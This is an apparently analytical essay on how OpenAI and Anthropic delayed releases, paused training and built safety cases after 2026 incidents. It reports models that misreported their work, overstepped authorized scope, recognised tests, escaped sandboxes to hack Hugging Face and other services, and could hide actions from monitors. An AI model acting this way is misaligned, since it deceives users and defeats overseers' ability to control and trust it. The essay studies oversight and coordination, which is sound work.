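OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

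Without waiting for a definite answer, OpenAI expanded the testing of its safeguards, tightened its security and arranged for government agencies and safety organizations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. More testing might have shown more precisely how dangerous the model was, but OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards without knowing that.

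OpenAI also kept some of Astra's cyber abilities from the general public after the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. These results come from Daybreak Blue, a special-access version, not the default version that most customers use.

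Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from almost everyone for weeks, while OpenAI withheld only Astra's help with writing cyberattacks, though with no end date. That restriction affects ordinary customers much less. An accountant can use Astra for spreadsheets as soon as it comes out, however long the restriction lasts.

The weakness of restricting one capability is that it depends on the developer's software to recognise and refuse dangerous requests. Someone who gets around the refusals can use the full capability, whereas an outsider could not send requests to Mythos Preview at all. The safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. In its system card for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks in testing and that it had changed which high-risk requests they refuse. For the new Astra,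 it planned to reduce cyber refusals only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it approves separately.

If a developer can trust its model to refuse requests for a dangerous capability, restricting that capability is usually better than restricting the whole model, because a delay would make everyone else wait and add little safety. If the developer can't trust those refusals, restricting the whole model would be safer.

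### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Neither kind of restriction would have solved the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in one respect. It showed less "model laziness", meaning that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

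But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It was more deceptive, as it did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

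These faults may be related to the improvement. A model that keeps going when a task gets difficult has more chances to overstep a limit, and training that rewards finishing tasks can also reward claiming to have finished them. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

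Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations, and press accounts of the decision gave no scores.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had also set a high standard. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore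 have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

Holding back GPT-6.1 was still not overcautious. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which stayed within its limits, and the release would have replaced it with a model that was worse at doing so. Users also depend more on an honest account of what an agent did as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision.

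OpenAI kept the base model of the version it withheld, hoping to use it for further reinforcement learning and to build later GPT-6 models from it. This makes withholding a version much less wasteful than it sounds, because pre-training is expensive and the faults may have come from post-training. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary from September, claims that GPT-6.1 could largely be trained within a week. If that is roughly right, OpenAI lost little training work by starting the last stage again.

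Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argued that skipping the version was also acceptable because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so users already had a very recent model and would soon get another. He thought OpenAI could learn from the failure and move on. Sam Altman similarly told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business.

OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned October date. At the pace of releases in 2023, skipping a version could have added nearly half a year to their wait.

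Mowshowitz's argument depends on the next version not having the same fault, which was only partly true of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, then released a successor that still had a weakness of that kind. Without scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the extra weeks removed.

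GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz infers that its results are more likely to mislead, so scores similar to the previous model's are a step backwards. At the least, they are weaker evidence than the same scores from a model that could not tell it was being tested. In the testing formula, λ falls when a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, so another month of the same tests may be worth little.

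### What waiting costs

The most direct loss from a delay is the work that people could have done with a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a rough idea of what customers were waiting for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. On another test of long assignments, it scored 6.2 points higher and produced 22% fewer output tokens. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have offered only some of these improvements, and customers had the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime.

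Delaying gains like these by a month is a modest loss for most office work, but a more serious one for people who need the model to repair vulnerable software. The daily loss from delay, b in the testing formula, therefore differs between uses. A developer can reduce it by giving defenders access while everyone else waits, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A delay also postpones what the developer would learn from users. Because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, OpenAI could not see how its greater persistence worked in real offices, where tasks are less tidy than in tests. OpenAI could still learn from internal use, but its staff are mostly technical people who know the model's weaknesses.

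Delaying a release makes the next increase in capability larger. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, long enough for time horizons to grow by about 63% if they double every 3.5 months. If a version had come out halfway, users would have seen two increases of about 27%.

All these drawbacks grow if a delay has no clear end. A developer can limit them by deciding at the start which result would allow the release and when it will give up on the version. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, it could set a maximum rate of false reports and unauthorized actions on fresh tasks, and move on to the next version if four weeks of further training did not bring the model within that limit. Staff would then know what they were working towards, and managers would find it harder to lower the standard in response to a rival's better release.

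## Should safety checks begin before release, during training and internal use?

Holding back a release protects people from what customers might do with a model, but not from harm the model causes earlier, while the developer is training, testing or using it internally. A developer that schedules its safety checks around the release date may give those earlier stages much less scrutiny.

OpenAI's agents caused this kind of harm in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, they broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A check just before release would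 have come too late to prevent this attack, which arose from a safety test. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

METR found that early safety policies typically scheduled evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But such tests do little good if developers act on bad results only at release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Astra was the first model to reach that level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI wrote that it "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The models that attacked Hugging Face were therefore apparently below the Critical level, and testing their capabilities more often would not have changed that.

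### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the attack, OpenAI stopped several parts of its research. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's August announcement, except for the date the largest run restarted, which is in *Path to Astra*. The last row relies mainly on OpenAI's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | What OpenAI required before restarting |
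|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Frontier models in research systems, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A more limited and secure way to run code, which OpenAI restored fairly quickly | A separate decision that each piece of work was safe to resume |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Stronger research environments that had withstood simulated attacks, and wider monitoring |
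| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests of model behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Releases to customers | Confirmation that the gap in its controls was closed, and more attempts to break out |

OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other models. Axios reported on 7 August that the company would slow the model's development and pause internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems.

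OpenAI said the August changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring, which continues after the pauses, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If its total computing power stayed fixed, the company could therefore do about 17% less of that work.

The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have blocked it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. An automatic switch also failed to stop the run, and staff shut it down two and a half hours after receiving an alert. This delay may have broken a rule OpenAI had described in August, that teams should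 pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape its research systems and found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a weaker assurance than saying that the agents could not escape.

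The 11 days are counted from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI first stopped the affected run and only later decided to stop the others, so the wider halt probably lasted less than 11 days. Even if all progress had stopped for 11 days, time horizons that double every 3.5 months would have grown only about 7% in that time. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, so the loss for that model could have been much larger than 11 days of work.

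OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol to customers on 29 September, during the halt. A developer with finished models in reserve can stop training for weeks without its customers noticing, so outsiders cannot tell from the pace of releases whether training has slowed.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in late July. Its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are the sets of tasks and tools a model practises with during training.

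Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's September halt because training in less risky environments could continue. Anthropic also kept finishing new models that autumn, so the pause did not stop all of its training. A narrow pause disrupts development less, but it protects outsiders only if the developer correctly identifies which environments are dangerous.

### A review before each step

Before deploying a model internally or externally, OpenAI reviews whether its protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. In November, the company grouped those protections into four layers: alignment, security and isolation, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring and response (凤凰网, *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情*, 2026).

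The evidence that matters most changes between stages. During training, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it relies more on keeping the model isolated, and reviewers mainly need evidence that the isolation works. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and internal systems, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains. Safety then depends on the model staying within its limits, or on other controls stopping it when it doesn't. Reviewers need evidence of how the model behaves with that access, for example whether it gets around restrictions or sends sensitive data where it should not.

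For this kind of harm, the move to internal deployment may matter more than the public release. Customers may give the model many new tasks, but OpenAI's staff have already connected it to the internet and to systems that most customers will never see. If a developer saved its most thorough review for release, the model would already have some of its most dangerous access by then.

OpenAI leaves some of the procedure open. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company acknowledges that the reviews slow its releases, but it has not set a minimum review time.

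Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help develop its successors. This sets a time for safety checks, but its value depends on what staff do with it. Tests that resemble the model's future research work could reveal much more than repeating old tests.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI wants structured documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and hopes this documentation will eventually become a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to deployment.

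A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each:

1. The model cannot reach the internet.
2. If it does, the monitoring will detect it.
3. If the monitoring detects it, someone or something will stop the run before the model does damage.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September, based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The monitoring did produce an alert, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so the safety case also needed evidence that an alert would stop the run promptly.

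Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model reaches the internet, a 10% chance that monitoring then misses it, and a 20% chance that staff respond too late to an alert. A reviewer who considers only the first two would put the chance of uncontrolled access at 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Including late responses raises it to 2.8%, or 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). This calculation assumes that a model able to escape is no better than others at avoiding detection. If monitoring missed such a model half the time, the chance would be 6%. These hypothetical figures show why reviewers should ask for every step in the argument and for evidence that a failure at one step does not make failure at another more likely.

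The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical evidence and records that OpenAI wants from developers:

- People and AI agents have checked the training data, and the scoring penalizes models that cheat.
- The developer has measured whether the model recognizes tests, and has set levels at which that would block the run.
- Checkpoints from frontier runs have tried to break out of the research systems, and the developer has closed any gaps they found.
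- The developer keeps records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for a run, and that each be able to veto the run (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The managers responsible for the run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to describe an incident as minor.

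Another proposal is that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, so that they can undo its effects. This partly addresses the worry that a model could pass on dangerous goals to a successor it helps build. If staff discovered the problem six months later, they would at least know which data and code to examine.

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

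### Stage boundaries and fixed dates

Reviews at stage boundaries examine a model just before it gains new access, while the developer can still refuse that access. But a stage can last for months, with no such review until it ends.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days and staff then use it for 80 days before its release. If the developer reviews the model at the start of training and before each later stage, the reviews fall on days 0, 100 and 180. A fault that appears at a random point in training would then be present for an average of 50 days before the next review. Reviewing every 30 days instead would cut this to about 16 days, but staff would use the model from day 100 to day 120 before anyone had reviewed it for that wider access.

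The developer can combine the two by reviewing at each boundary and restarting the 30-day count there. Its reviews would fall on days 0, 30, 60, 90, 100, 130, 160 and 180. This schedule has eight reviews, only one more than the 30-day schedule alone, and closes both gaps.

Fixed dates are especially useful in a long internal deployment, because staff may connect the same model to new systems and give it longer tasks. OpenAI's long-horizon model had failures during internal use that its earlier tests had missed, so a review before that use began would probably have missed them too. Some internal models may never be released, so a review before release would never happen. California's quarterly summaries and Anthropic's risk reports do not ensure that later tests happen, because their deadlines are for reports, not tests.

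A developer also has some freedom to decide when a model enters a new stage. OpenAI's research stage includes training models, testing them and using them in isolated environments. A model could therefore do months of valuable research work before it formally enters internal deployment. Defining the boundary by what the model can access and what work it does, rather than by the name of a stage, would leave the developer less discretion.

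An alert caught the September incident, which began and ended within hours, too quickly for either kind of schedule to catch. OpenAI then stopped other runs too because of the incident. A schedule for training therefore also needs a rule about which incidents require a new review before work continues.

### Can the company judge its own evidence?

OpenAI's managers decide whether its evidence is good enough, and the company loses money if a training run stops. The board gives some protection, because its Safety and Security Committee does not simply approve everything. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had asked for more data many other times, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But his testimony concerned releases, and a committee deciding whether to stop a training run would depend heavily on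 what staff told it.

Others believe OpenAI's incentives are a serious problem. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If these allegations are even partly right, more internal reviews would achieve little without someone outside the company to check them.

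Reviews can also become routine. OpenAI released five GPT-6 models in 53 days. Separate reviews before internal and external deployment of each would have meant ten reviews, or about one every five days. Reviewers would naturally reuse the argument from the previous model, which would usually be reasonable for a minor update. But they might also reuse an assumption that is no longer true. For example, they might assume that an environment that contained the last model will contain a more capable one. OpenAI's proposal to attack its systems with new checkpoints addresses this well because it produces new evidence about that assumption, on which much of the argument depends. Giving several managers a veto helps less if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

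### When a pause also stops safety research

Stopping tests can leave a developer knowing less about its models when it most needs to understand them. In August, OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first and keeping smaller evaluations running. The September halt covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so some safety research probably stopped too.

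Exempting all safety work would not be a good solution, because the Hugging Face attack and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed all started in evaluations. A cyber evaluation can be more dangerous than ordinary training because testers ask the model to attack things. A better approach would be to exempt particular tests whose environment the developer has already checked. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in September, because it required attempts to break out before it would restart, and those attempts depended on AI agents using tools.

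A developer could prepare for the next pause by keeping a small, separate test environment ready. Researchers could then resume the most important work within a day or two, and managers would have one less reason to hesitate before stopping everything else. The environment would cost money and sit partly idle, but it would have been very useful to a developer that paused twice in two months.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

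Letting outsiders see the evidence before release is the main reply to the objection that companies judge themselves. This can find real problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

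In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic announced a similar programme. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The details below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements. A dash means the announcements give no length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limit |
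|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
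| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in post-training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | – | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see training checkpoints and internal records, which is more access than outside testers usually get. Much of their work concerns stages before release. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

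But assessors still have much less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, wrote that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

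The assessments' limited scope is a bigger limitation than the missing Slack access. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that the company's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether managers ignored a bad result. Transluce's follow-on work should come closer to checking this, because OpenAI plans to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

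Apollo's reports will also come too late for some of the decisions they describe, though they may still improve later training runs. Its four months will end around March 2027, and at the recent pace OpenAI could replace its best model once or twice before then. OpenAI's proposal gives the vetoes to its own managers, while the assessors' main power is to publish. OpenAI could give outsiders more influence and still keep control by asking them to verify a repair before a halted run restarts, and by publishing their answer even if it decides to restart anyway.

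## Can one developer slow down if its rivals do not?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Two developers may therefore both rush even when both would rather wait.

Suppose developers A and B finish similar models on the same day, and each can test for two weeks or for eight. If they release together, each earns $500 million. If one releases six weeks earlier, it takes $200 million of the other's sales. Each rushed release also brings a risk of a serious accident. On average this costs each developer $150 million, whichever of them caused it, because customers lose trust in both. The table shows what each earns, in millions of dollars:

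| | B tests for eight weeks | B tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for eight weeks** | A 500, B 500 | A 150, B 550 |
| **A tests for two weeks** | A 550, B 150 | A 200, B 200 |

Whatever B does, A earns $50 million more by rushing, and B is in the same position. Both therefore rush and earn $200 million each, although they would have earned $500 million each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because releasing first brings in $200 million and costs the developer only $150 million in expected damage. A fine of more than $50 million for each rushed release would make both developers wait.

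### Visible delays, a clear lead and a third developer

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose two developers can each see how long the other tested. Each tests for eight weeks until the other rushes, and from then on it always rushes too. The first to rush gains $50 million once and loses $300 million in every later round. Waiting is better if, after every round, the chance of another is above one in seven.

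Mutual restraint can fail if developers can't see each other's delays. Companies seldom publish how long they tested a model, so a developer could rush several releases before its rival noticed. Restraint can also fail if a developer believes its next model will decide the race, for example by speeding up its research so much that nobody can catch it. That developer then has little reason to fear losing later rounds.

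A clear lead makes waiting easier. If A is three months ahead, it can test for six more weeks and still release first. The extra testing avoids $150 million in expected damage, so it is worthwhile unless six weeks of sales are worth more. But often only a few months separate the leading American developers, so one long delay could use up most of a lead.

The example changes if there is a third developer, C, which matches the other two and always rushes. If A and B both wait, each loses $200 million in sales to C and $150 million to the risk from C's model, which leaves $150 million. If all three rush, each earns $50 million. Waiting together is still better, but the benefit has fallen from $300 million each to $100 million. If B breaks the agreement and shares A's lost customers with C, it earns $300 million, so the gain from cheating has tripled to $150 million. The agreement now holds only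 if the chance of another round is above 60%.

The example assumes that an accident hurts both developers equally, but some harm falls more heavily on whoever causes it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to stop its own research and repair its own systems. A developer that slows down to prevent that kind of accident gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do. It gets much less benefit from slowing down to prevent misuse if criminals can use a rival's model instead.

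### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language in February 2026. It also turned some future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

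Anthropic said it made the change in response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The two-developer example shows only that waiting alone is bad for the developer. Anthropic claims that it could also be bad for everyone else, which is true only if Anthropic's work at the frontier reduces risk by more than its competition with other developers adds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing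 the Frontier Essay* that a company can have that influence from second place too, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the race. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is plausible but unproven.

Version 3.1 of the policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
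- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with one careless rival, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Yet the pressure to rush is greatest in such a race. The policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

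The second commitment has another weakness. If two developers adopted it, each could wait for proof that the other was careful, and neither would have to go first.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have meant giving up revenue, it would also have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that a report justifying a release despite unacceptable risk would have the same effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

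Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not keep.

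The point about honesty is fair, but the new policy shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic would previously have had to justify lowering its standards, whereas now someone has to show that a condition for raising them has been met, and competing companies hold most of the evidence.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to Anthropic's old arrangement. It allows OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

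The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one more product prevents little harm. That may be true of a single developer's decision, but every developer can reason the same way. If a rival blocks half of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The rule about overall risk should prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI itself judges whether a reduction would break that rule.

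The public announcement is the most useful condition because other developers, customers and governments would learn that one company's weak safeguards were lowering standards elsewhere while there might still be time to respond. Anthropic no longer promises the higher standard, so its policy has no direct equivalent.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, staff at AI developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It could not bind their employers, but company leaders soon took up the idea. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach.

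The next day, Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents could do. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

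Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
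3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify compliance.

When Amodei wrote, the only commitment in place was Anthropic's, under the first step. He says some forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it usually bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

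Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would slow releases but not the competition to develop new capabilities internally.

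Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's" AI development.

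Others distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that preserves their current ranking. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmful.

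### What followed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing may make delays more visible, which helps in the two-developer example, but the reported terms don't include a minimum testing time or a limit on progress.

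OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also began setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By October, they had not agreed on key questions, according to Inc. Russia, which summarized The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed this kind of regulation because they thought it would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Altman told staff that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" and almost none were workable. He also said OpenAI could not risk falling behind its rivals.

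Both leading companies made new proposals on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that shared standards are meant to stop careful developers from losing out, and that OpenAI says its own September pause hurt it competitively. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty.

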